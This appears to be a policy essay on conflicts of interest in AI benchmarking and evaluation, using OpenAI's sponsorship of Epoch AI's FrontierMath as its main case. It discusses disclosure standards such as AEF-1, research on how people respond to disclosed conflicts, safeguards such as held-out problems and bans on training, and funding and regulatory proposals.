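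NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, requires authors to declare the funding behind a paper and their competing financial interests outside it. This is a big improvement on the late 2010s, when machine learning papers hardly ever had conflict of interest statements. But journal and conference rules apply only to people who submit papers. They did not cover FrontierMath when most people heard about it, because Epoch AI first published it on a public server and OpenAI announced o3's score in a livestream.

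Researchers have proposed templates that would accompany an evaluation wherever it appears. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists six kinds of context that a report should give: who the evaluators are, what they tested, how they tested it, what access and resources they had, the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the work. Integrity covers how the company chose the evaluators and who paid them.

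They then scored 20 reports on advanced AI models, published between 2023 and 2025, from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive). Integrity had the lowest average score, 0.15. Only three reports, all written by AI developers, scored above zero on it. The seven reports by METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute scored zero. These evaluators may have had few conflicts of interest to disclose. METR, for example, refuses money from AI companies, and saying so in each report would presumably have earned it a point. But someone who reads only the report would not know about the policy.

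Of the 25 earlier works on evaluation that Staufer and colleagues reviewed, 14 did not mention integrity in this sense.

Evaluation Cards, the database of published scores from Reuel and colleagues, records whether the developer, a third party, or both together ran each evaluation, but not who paid. Epoch AI's test of o3 would presumably count as a third-party result, although OpenAI had commissioned the benchmark and owned the problems. Two more fields, one for who paid for the benchmark and one for who paid for the run, would make the funding clear.

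Reuel and colleagues warn that evaluators have not widely adopted long forms, because they are burdensome to fill in and repeat work. Their system therefore takes most of its information from documents already published. Even so, the typical benchmark had only 10.7% of the information they looked for. A new field for funding would mostly stay empty unless benchmark builders disclosed their funding in their papers and on their results pages, in words that software can find.

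### AEF-1 and the objections to it

On 4 December 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, a standard written specifically for outside evaluators. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, so evaluators wrote the rules for judging their own independence. Professional bodies often do this, including ICAEW, the accountancy body.

The standard includes a checklist, which requires that the company whose system is under test "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator" and that the evaluator "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation". More specific questions include whether any staff working on the evaluation "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". Evaluators must also disclose any shares that a competitor holds in them.

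Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the standard is full of loopholes. In his hypothetical example, a brother and sister found an AI company with their father's money. The brother gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and starts an evaluator that their father's charity funds. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job there at four times his salary. The brother also worries that a critical report would cost him future invitations. Bak-Coleman says that no specific question in the checklist would catch any of this.

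He seems to be right about the questions. But the general condition covers most of the case, since a job offer from the company under test is obviously a potential conflict of interest. In practice, disclosure depends on whether people apply the general condition or only answer the questions they are asked.

#### The job talks at METR

METR's assessment of Anthropic shows how a checklist can miss a conflict of interest. One of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR accurately answered "No" to the checklist's question about simultaneous employment, since job talks are not employment, but it reported the talks in the assessment's disclosures, to which Bak-Coleman links.

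Other reports have disclosed less. METR's risk report on several companies, including OpenAI, credits a contributor who had recently left OpenAI, and Bak-Coleman found that the report's AEF-1 checklist doesn't mention that person's previous job. He also found that a co-author of a Transluce report evaluating GPT-4o had consulted for OpenAI, and that OpenAI lists this person as a contributor to its own safety report on the model. There is no sign that either person skewed their work, and both mention the ties on their own websites, but readers shouldn't have to look up every contributor to find out.

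Adding a time period to the AEF-1 question would close most of this gap. The journal *PNAS* treats competing interests as relevant for 48 months before submission. The question could become: "In the past 48 months, has anyone working on this evaluation worked for, advised, received money from or discussed a job with the company or a direct competitor?" For an evaluation in December 2026, this would go back to about the launch of ChatGPT, so many evaluators would have to answer "yes". The question is still worth asking, because a "yes" only requires them to explain, and people in a field where many have worked for the labs should be able to admit it.

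Privacy is a better objection, particularly for job discussions, which people often hide from their current employer. Staufer and colleagues suggest that evaluators can report anonymous totals about their staff's backgrounds. "One of the nine people on this project was discussing a job with Anthropic" would be enough for most readers, if the evaluator also says whether that person kept working on the conclusions. But staff would still have to tell the evaluator about their job discussions so that it could report them.

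#### Competitors, relatives, access and donors

AEF-1 bars control by the company under test, but it doesn't expressly bar control by a competitor. Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, which works inside OpenAI and has Anthropic as an investor, though he notes that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over it. If Anthropic still holds its shares, Goodfire would have to disclose them, but the arrangement could go ahead. He contrasts this with the rules of two American heart associations, whose guideline panels treat a member's tie to a company as relevant if that company makes a competing product. Members with such ties can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations affected.

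People involved in the AI Evaluator Forum had responded to Bak-Coleman's earlier post by directing him to AEF-1. The Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from September, predates both posts but is stricter on this point. It calls for embedded evaluators that no frontier AI company owns or governs, so a lab could not control the organisation that assesses its rival. A small shareholding would probably still be allowed.

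The letter also rules out "other significant commercial business" with the labs. Accenture, which also promotes Anthropic's tools to businesses, would have trouble meeting this condition. But the letter is an appeal to AI companies and has no checklist that readers could use to judge whether a particular evaluator complies.

Bak-Coleman's remaining objections concern relatives and friends, future access, and donors with shares in AI companies. Evaluators can ask their staff about relatives, though asking about friends soon becomes unreasonable in a field this small. Future access is easy to disclose. Transluce has already announced that it hopes to begin a longer assessment at OpenAI in early 2027, and could say so in its report on the company. Donors' shares are the hardest to disclose, because an evaluator may not know what its donors own, and money from pooled funds comes from many people.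 A sensible compromise might be to ask only donors who provide a large part of the budget.

### Who needs to know, and by when

Contributors, readers and people who quote a score rely on the builder at different times, so one announcement can't serve them all.

| Audience | Deadline | Decision they face | Minimum they need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question writers and graders | Before they agree to work | Whether to take part, and at what price | Who is paying, who will own and see their work, and what they may say about it |
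| Readers of the benchmark | First publication, including drafts on public servers | How far to trust the scores | The full disclosure |
| Buyers and journalists | Every time someone cites a score | Whether it supports a purchase or a story | A sentence on who paid and who can read the questions, with a link to the rest |
| All of them | When the terms change | Whether to revise an earlier judgement | A dated notice, and a message to contributors |

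These deadlines rest on two premises. The first is that a disclosure is most useful to people who still have a decision to make. A mathematician who learns the client's name after handing over the problems can complain, but can no longer refuse to supply them. The second is that the builder already knows the facts by each deadline. Epoch AI knew its client's name before 7 November 2024, because it had asked OpenAI for permission to publish it. If both premises hold, a delay takes a choice away from the audience and needs a good reason.

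Silence does more harm to contributors than to readers, because contributors can't take back their work, while readers can change their minds about a score later. But many readers never see the correction. Anyone who read the press coverage of FrontierMath in November 2024 and didn't follow a forum dispute two months later may still believe that no lab had the questions.

A change of terms needs its own announcement for the same reason. To find out who paid for the 2026 review of FrontierMath's answers, a reader had to find Epoch AI's funders page and guess that the data audit listed there was the same review.

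### Reasons for waiting

A lab that pays an evaluator to test an unreleased model may have a good reason to keep the funding secret until release, because disclosing it would reveal that the model exists. This reason hardly applies to funding a benchmark. If people had known in autumn 2024 that OpenAI was buying hard mathematics problems, they would have learned that it wanted to measure its models' mathematical ability, which its rivals could easily have guessed.

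Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information relevant to safety could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power or training. These are reasonable grounds for redacting technical evidence, but poor grounds for hiding who sponsored a test, who owns it or who can read the answers, since none of that would help anyone build a model or a weapon.

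*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends that evaluators be as transparent as possible by default. Whoever wants secrecy then has to justify it for each item.

In practice, confidentiality clauses often restrict what evaluators can disclose. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a contract seen by the agency allows labs to bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without consent. The labs' public promises may not match their contracts. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September 2026 that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that, as of 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its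 discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. Readers can settle such disagreements only if evaluators publish the terms they have signed.

OpenAI told Reuters that evaluators can disclose whether it has made "major" redactions, which leaves open who decides which redactions count as major. METR's terms with Anthropic are better for readers, because METR can also disclose whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

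A benchmark builder has the best chance of protecting its right to disclose before it signs the contract, when it can insist that the confidentiality clause exempt the sponsor's name, ownership of the benchmark, and the sponsor's access to data and rights over publication. A small organisation may find this hard to demand from a rich client. It would be easier if most builders used the same standard terms, because the lab couldn't easily switch to a less demanding one.

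The sponsor could still have time to check the facts. METR sent companies a draft of its risk report a week before publication, for notice, not approval, and made small corrections in response. A similar time limit would have helped Epoch AI, which asked for permission and published without an answer. A builder can postpone its paper until the sponsor answers, but the sponsor can then block publication by not replying. A better clause would let the builder name the sponsor a week or two after giving notice.

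#### Naming only "an AI company"

A benchmark builder that has already signed a strict confidentiality clause can still disclose some facts about its funding. Epoch AI says it was allowed to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring FrontierMath, and that it told some of them.

Telling contributors only that "an AI company" was paying would have let a mathematician who objected to working for any AI lab turn down the job, but it would not have helped someone who objected to OpenAI in particular. It would also have been of limited use without the terms of the funding, because contributors could still have assumed that the company would never see the answers.

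Partial disclosure is enough for readers at first. When Epoch AI published FrontierMath, no model had solved more than 2% of the problems, so it mattered little which company could read them. Once a model got a high score, an anonymous sponsor would have cast suspicion on every lab, including those that had never seen a problem. The sponsor's name therefore has to be public by the time anyone announces a good result. OpenAI's name came out in time, but the details of who owned the problems and who had access to them did not.

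### What the lab owes its audience

Most people learn of a score from the lab's announcement rather than the benchmark's website. The lab knows the terms of the deal, writes the announcement and gains the most from the publicity. It should therefore disclose the sponsorship next to the score, in the same place and type size as its other notes on the test.

One sentence would be enough for FrontierMath: "OpenAI paid for this benchmark, owns most of the problems and can read most of the answers." OpenAI could have included it in the footnotes on its GPT-6 Astra launch page. According to Reuters, OpenAI said in September 2026 that labs and assessors should disclose methods and conflicts of interest. It was referring to outside assessors, but a commissioned benchmark raises the same concern.

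The lab should also release the builder from any confidentiality clause before it cites the score. Otherwise it can advertise a result that appears independent while the only people who could correct that impression have to keep quiet. A builder could also require in its contract that the lab publish the disclosure if it uses the score in marketing.

A lab that pays for an evaluation should disclose this even if it doesn't own the test. Google DeepMind was Epoch AI's client when Epoch AI evaluated Google DeepMind's "AI co-mathematician" on FrontierMath, so Google should mention this wherever it advertises the result. A lab whose model Epoch AI tested without payment has no funding to disclose, but it may want to point out that a competitor owns most of the problems.

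### A disclosure that FrontierMath could have carried

The following paragraph, about a hundred words long, would have fitted on the first page of the November 2024 paper. It is based on terms that Epoch AI published in January 2025, some of which the two organisations may have agreed only after the paper came out. Brackets mark facts that neither organisation has published.

> OpenAI commissioned this benchmark, paid Epoch AI [amount] for it and gave technical advice. It owns all 300 problems. It will have all the questions, but the solutions to only 250. OpenAI has promised verbally not to train models on the problems, but we cannot check this. We may test any company's models and publish the scores without OpenAI's approval, but need its permission to share the problems. In the past four years, [number] of our staff have worked for, advised or held shares in AI companies. The other contract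 terms are confidential. We told all contributors this on [date].

The acknowledgement that Epoch AI added in December had 11 words. A longer version would not have satisfied the mathematicians who didn't want to work for OpenAI, but they would have known in time to refuse. Readers would also have known, before OpenAI announced a record score, that it had most of the answers.

If OpenAI had still withheld permission on 7 November, Epoch AI could have written "an AI company" instead of the name and said it would identify the sponsor before publishing or endorsing any score from that company's models. The rest of the paragraph could have stayed the same, unless the clause also covered the sponsor's rights. Besiroglu's account suggests that it covered at least OpenAI's access to the data. If so, Epoch AI would have had to either postpone the paper or publish the benchmark without telling readers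 who had the answers.

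## What disclosure cannot fix, and other safeguards

Even with full disclosure, readers of OpenAI's announcement could not have worked out whether to treat o3's 25% score on FrontierMath as 25%, 20% or 10%. Experiments on how people respond to such disclosures have had mostly discouraging results.

### The coin-jar experiment

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested what happens when advisers must disclose a conflict of interest. According to Cain's dissertation of the same title, 147 students each acted as an adviser or an estimator. Estimators saw six jars of coins for about ten seconds from three feet away, guessed their value, and earned more for closer guesses. Advisers could examine the jars closely, knew that each held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value for an estimator to read.

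Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate. The others had a conflict of interest because they earned more the further the estimator guessed above the true value. In one version of the experiment, a note in large bold type under the suggestion explained this incentive to the estimator. Another version had no note.

| What advisers earned money for | Average suggestion | Average guess | Average distance between the two | Estimators' average error |
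|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate guesses | $16.48 | $14.21 | $3.61 | $5.25 |
| High guesses, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 | $5.17 | $5.14 |
| High guesses, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 | $7.64 | $6.69 |

Advisers with a conflict of interest inflated their suggestions, and they inflated them more when estimators knew about the conflict. Disclosure raised the average suggestion by $4.00, but estimators discounted the suggestions by only about $2.50 more. Estimators' errors grew by 30%. They earned about a fifth less than estimators who were not told of the conflict, while advisers earned about a quarter more, although both differences narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

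The students tended to guess too low, so inflated advice sometimes brought them closer to the truth, which complicates the result. The jars were worth $18.16 on average, and the estimators who got a warning were almost exactly right on average. But their individual guesses were further off than those of estimators who got no warning, because they missed in both directions.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, used a more familiar task to avoid this problem. They had 261 people estimate or advise on the prices of four Pittsburgh houses that had sold for between $175,000 and about $200,000. Advisers with an incentive to push the price up suggested $236,137 on average when they did not disclose it and $255,394 when they did. Advisers paid more for accuracy suggested about $204,500. Estimators again earned less after disclosure, according to Loewenstein,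 Cain and Sah (2011), in *The Limits of Transparency*. A later replication found the same exaggeration by advisers, but little or no effect on the estimators' guesses.

Advisers who disclose a conflict may exaggerate because they expect listeners to discount the advice. They may also feel less guilty about exaggerating, since they have warned the listener. The evidence for the second explanation is stronger. In a follow-up study, people judged misleading advice less unethical if the adviser had disclosed the conflict first.

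The lab that funds a benchmark has more room to exaggerate than the organisation that builds it. A lab that has disclosed its funding in a footnote may feel freer to put a flattering number in the headline.

### When disclosure works better

*Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) reviews three later experiments that were more favourable to disclosure. Koch and Schmidt found that disclosure reduced bias when listeners got feedback and advisers could earn a reputation. Church and Kuang found the same when listeners could punish bad advice, as did Sah when the advisers' profession had a strong norm of putting clients first.

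Cain and Banker reply that these experiments made dishonesty unrealistically easy to spot. Advisers often knew a narrow range that contained the true value, and some gave advice outside it, which could only be a lie. Outside the laboratory, most biased advisers believe what they say, and nobody can prove otherwise.

FrontierMath fits their reply fairly well. OpenAI has a reputation to protect, and readers got feedback when o3 scored about 10% in Epoch AI's test. But the drop had several innocent explanations, so it didn't show that anyone had misled readers.

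Some of the problems with disclosure are unlikely to affect benchmarks. In one experiment, advisers recommended the worse of two lotteries because they would gain from it. Disclosing this raised the share of people who followed the advice from 52% to 81%, because people felt awkward about refusing someone who had just admitted to wanting their help. *The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) reports that the effect largely disappeared when a third party disclosed the conflict. People who read a benchmark score on a website are unlikely to feel this awkwardness, because they have no adviser to refuse.

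More worryingly for benchmarks, Sah also found that readers were more persuaded by a blog post about a flat-hunting website when a bold notice disclosed that the website had paid for it, apparently because sponsorship made the blogger look like an expert. Fewer than half of them remembered the notice. The line "This project is supported by OpenAI" on FrontierMath's landing page could similarly make the benchmark look more important. When Sah and her colleagues asked readers to write down their thoughts about the notice, the post became less persuasive, but it was often still at least as persuasive as it was without a notice.

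Disclosure can also have no effect. In a trial at the Cleveland Clinic with about 1,900 patients, some received a letter before their appointment about their doctor's financial ties to industry. Of those, 57% knew about the ties afterwards, but they trusted the doctor as much as other patients did. Disclosure may not affect professional readers either. According to Lab Manager's *Study*, disclosed conflicts made no difference to the judgements of a journal's peer reviewers.

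The best argument for disclosure may be that it discourages conflicts before anyone signs a contract. Sah reports that advisers often avoid a conflict when they know they will have to disclose it. The effect is weaker if an organisation can accept the money first and disclose it later, as Epoch AI did with FrontierMath.

### How much to take off a score

Loewenstein and colleagues explain that people can discount advice properly only if they have a "mental model" of how the conflict affects the adviser. For a sponsored benchmark, the reader would need to know what the sponsor wants, what it could do to get it, and whether it did. The right discount is zero if the sponsor did nothing, and otherwise depends on what it did. In the experiment described earlier, picking the luckiest of 20 versions would add less than five points, while training on the test raised a small model's score by about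 11.

People trust research less when they learn of a conflict of interest, but they adjust only crudely for its size. A team including the economist Luigi Zingales showed economists and about 1,500 other Americans summaries of research papers, then told them about a conflict of interest. Trust in the findings fell by 30% on average, according to Chicago Booth's *Scholars’ Conflicts of Interest Matter*. A $10,000 consulting fee reduced trust by 37%, and a $1 million fee reduced it by 44%.

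No single discount for OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath would have been right for both o3 and GPT-5.5 Pro. Taking 30% off every score would reduce the 25.2% OpenAI reported for o3 to 17.6%, still well above the 10% that Epoch AI measured for the released model. It would reduce GPT-5.5 Pro's 52.4% to 36.7%, although the model scored about 88% once Epoch AI had corrected the faulty problems. This calculation is only an illustration, because the survey measured trust and not scores.

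The survey also suggests which facts are worth disclosing. When an organisation with a stake in the results supplied the data, trust fell by 20% to 52%, depending on how much control the researchers had over the data. Readers responded much more to control than to the size of a fee, so disclosing who owns the questions and can read the answers would probably influence them more than disclosing the amount paid.

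In one of the experiments, people gave less weight to conflicted advice when they also had advice from someone without a conflict. But Loewenstein and colleagues found that this worked only when the bias was obvious, both sources were clearly labelled, and people saw both pieces of advice at the same time. For benchmarks, this would mean publishing a sponsored score next to one from an independent test of the same subject.

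### Safeguards that change the arrangement

Since readers can't correct for a conflict of interest, builders and labs have to do more of the work themselves.

| Safeguard | Risk it removes | What it costs | Who has tried it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The builder keeps ownership | The sponsor decides who else may see the problems | The sponsor gets less, so it may pay less | Epoch AI, with its Open Problems |
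| No lab can see the questions or answers | The lab trains on them or uses them to choose a model | Labs can't use the test in development | Epoch AI, for 20 Tier 4 problems |
| A written ban on training | Deliberate training, if someone would report it | Very little | Not FrontierMath, whose ban was verbal |
| A guaranteed right to publish | The lab blocks a bad result | The lab may share less | Epoch AI with FrontierMath, METR at Anthropic |
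| Recusal | One person's job hopes, shares or friendships | The organisation loses scarce experts | Apollo Research, GovAI |
| Refusing lab money | The builder's hope of another contract | Donors or governments have to pay | METR |

Hiding all the questions and answers from the lab protects the score best, because the builder then doesn't need to detect cheating. A small held-out set can reveal cheating only if the model scores much lower on it than on the other problems, by about 25 points on a set like Tier 4. Testing a model on the lab's own servers can expose the questions, so the builder can either replace problems after a few tests, which is expensive, or get the lab to agree not to store them.

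A written ban on using the benchmark for training is worth having because it takes little effort to add. The ban should also cover using the benchmark to choose between versions of a model, and commissioning practice problems that imitate it. It would work better with a penalty, such as removing the lab's score, as Arena does when a lab releases a different model from the one tested.

A right to publish is useful only if the evaluator dares to use it. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a common fund with a protected channel for assessors to report interference, and penalties for companies that retaliate.

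Recusal is the hardest safeguard to apply to a small builder, because the conflict belongs to the whole organisation. A partial solution is to separate duties, so that the people who decide which problems are faulty don't negotiate with the client or know whose models would gain. Koivula and Tlaie also want assessors who work with a single company to rotate after a set period, as auditors of listed companies in the UK must. Rotation would suit evaluators better than benchmark builders, whose main asset is a collection of problems that took years to develop.

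Ownership, secrecy and training bans protect the test from the sponsor, but they don't stop the builder from wanting to please the sponsor. Refusing the money does remove that motive, although METR, which refuses it, still depends on labs for access. A builder that needs the money should probably insist on ownership and secrecy first, because without them a lab can gain an advantage over its rivals even if the builder is impartial.

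### FrontierMath: Open Problems

Epoch AI applied several of these safeguards in FrontierMath: Open Problems. It kept sole ownership of the collection, and no lab can train on the answers because the problems are unsolved.

Epoch AI runs new flagship models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on each problem four times. It doesn't publish percentage scores, and it adds a solution to its main chart only after a mathematician confirms it. A sponsor therefore gains little from luck, because a lab that solves a problem once in ten thousand attempts has still solved it.

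Any lab can buy access to the verifiers, the programs that check solutions, though only OpenAI had done so by the launch in July 2026. The proceeds help fund the benchmark, and most of its cost is paying the mathematicians who write the problems and verifiers.

A buyer can check as many attempts as it likes and could use the verifier to train its models. Others can email a solution to Epoch AI, which will try to check it promptly, but that is too slow for training. Some verifiers also accept strong numerical evidence instead of a proof, so a lab that has one could find answers that pass without solving the problem. Epoch AI expects to have to adjust some verifiers, and the check by a mathematician should catch most answers that pass wrongly.

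Selling access openly removes the exclusivity that made the original FrontierMath unfair to OpenAI's rivals, since Google or Anthropic can now buy the same access. The conflict of interest remains, because Epoch AI still earns money from a lab whose success it reports and has an incentive to keep that lab paying.

The conflict now mainly affects which problems Epoch AI includes and how important it says they are. Buyers will want problems that AI has some chance of solving and that will make news if it does. Epoch AI accepts only problems whose solutions a computer can check, so the collection leans towards combinatorics and number theory. Epoch AI concedes that AI may be especially well suited to such problems. The rule has a good technical reason, but it also happens to suit buyers.

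Epoch AI also sorts the problems into four tiers, from "Moderately Interesting" to "Breakthrough". A lab would rather announce a breakthrough, so its funding could influence the ratings. This risk is smaller because an editorial board of three mathematicians reviews the problems, and Epoch AI chose the lower tier when it was in doubt. Other mathematicians can also judge how important a solution is, whereas few people could check the private problems behind o3's 25% score.

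Open sale would reduce Epoch AI's dependence on OpenAI only if other labs bought access too. Epoch AI would lose all its verifier income if a sole buyer left, but only a fifth if one of five equal buyers did. A fee that only the richest labs can afford would shut out universities and small companies almost as effectively as an exclusive contract. Epoch AI asks interested buyers to email and doesn't give a price in its published answers about the benchmark.

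On balance, open sale moves the conflict to where it can do less harm. Epoch AI could improve the arrangement by stating next to each AI solution whether the lab had bought the verifier.

### Pooled and public money

Koivula and Tlaie proposed in July 2025 that AI companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. They suggested that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. At the spending levels they cite, $19 billion to $100 billion, each company would contribute about $10 million to $50 million, and five such companies would contribute $48 million to $250 million in total. A single company's contribution at the upper end, $50 million, is about as much as all the gifts Epoch AI has listed since 2022.

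A central fund to pay assessors would stop a lab from rewarding a friendly assessor or dropping a critical one. The pollution audits in Gujarat are some evidence that this helps, although central payment was only one of several changes there. Koivula and Tlaie would let the fund choose the assessors, so much would depend on who runs it.

They want an independent nonprofit to run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. They look to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, for the first money and the founding members. This is practical because the Forum already has an AI Safety Fund, which the nonprofit Meridian Institute ran independently at first. But a fund that the labs start and finance could still favour the labs as a group. They might agree on entry requirements that exclude critics, or reduce their contributions after a bad year. A legally fixed levy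 would prevent such cuts, and keeping company representatives off the committee that makes the awards would help stop the labs from excluding critics.

The fund would pay for safety assessments, but it isn't clear that it would cover benchmarks of ability. The Frontier Model Forum also calls for "sustainable funding models" in its report on outside assessments, but the report expressly leaves out general tests of model performance. Pooled money suits benchmarks well, because every lab can use the same good mathematics test. Without a levy, though, each lab would prefer to let the others pay.

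In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) list other possible payers, including insurers, regulators and businesses that use AI. The paper shows particular interest in insurers and regulators, who want to know the true risk, but it doesn't recommend any funding model yet because there is little evidence on how well each works. Insurers probably wouldn't pay for something like FrontierMath, since they lose nothing if a mathematics score is too high.

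Governments can pay for tests directly. The UK's AI Security Institute has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, according to Brundage and colleagues, and its American counterpart has far less. In May 2026 the US government signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

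*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, compares having government institutes build evaluations with giving grants to outside builders. Institutes are independent of the labs and can use classified information, but their work is expensive and does little to help outside builders grow. Grants encourage new methods and replication, but give the government less control over quality.

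Governments have conflicts of interest too. A government that wants its country's companies to win the AI race is not a neutral judge of foreign models, and it may not want to publish results that embarrass companies at home. For a mathematics benchmark, grants awarded by a panel of mathematicians seem better than a government test, because the panel would have no stake in any lab's score as long as its members declared their own ties.

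### What the rules require

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has the strongest requirement for outside evaluation. Brundage and colleagues explain that companies that sign it must have independent outsiders evaluate their models, including after release, unless they cannot find qualified evaluators. This exception could apply often while there are so few evaluators. Signing is voluntary, but companies that comply with the Code are presumed to meet the AI Act. As of January 2026, Meta and the Chinese AI companies had not signed.

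NPR reported in autumn 2026 that the AI Act only recommends outside evaluators and that no law required AI companies to use them, which would mean that no US state had such a mandate. Fathom, a nonprofit, has been promoting legislation for "independent verification organizations" that would check AI companies' work. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, includes a subtitle on independent verification but is not law.

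In the White House accord of 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, promised to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, who would assess whether their safety controls work. The accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method (Kumari, *US AI accord*). The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027. The pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

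Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the accord's main weakness is that it doesn't define who is qualified, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could both keep their promise with audits of very different quality. A company could even hire a firm that helped design the controls it was auditing. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter requirements, but her description of the accord is accurate.

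Brundage and colleagues would fill these gaps with mandatory disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between labs and auditors. They also propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Many of the contributors work for organisations that such a body would regulate, including METR, Apollo Research and Epoch AI, so at least some people in the field seem willing to accept more oversight.

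None of these rules applies to benchmark builders. The Code and the accord put duties on AI companies and concern safety, while FrontierMath measures mathematical ability. A lab could sign both and still commission a benchmark on the terms OpenAI got in 2024, which included ownership, access to most of the answers and a confidentiality clause. The gap is particularly odd in the EU, where benchmarks help determine which models face the strictest duties. The companies behind the accord have agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and they could start by promising to name the sponsor of any benchmark they advertise.
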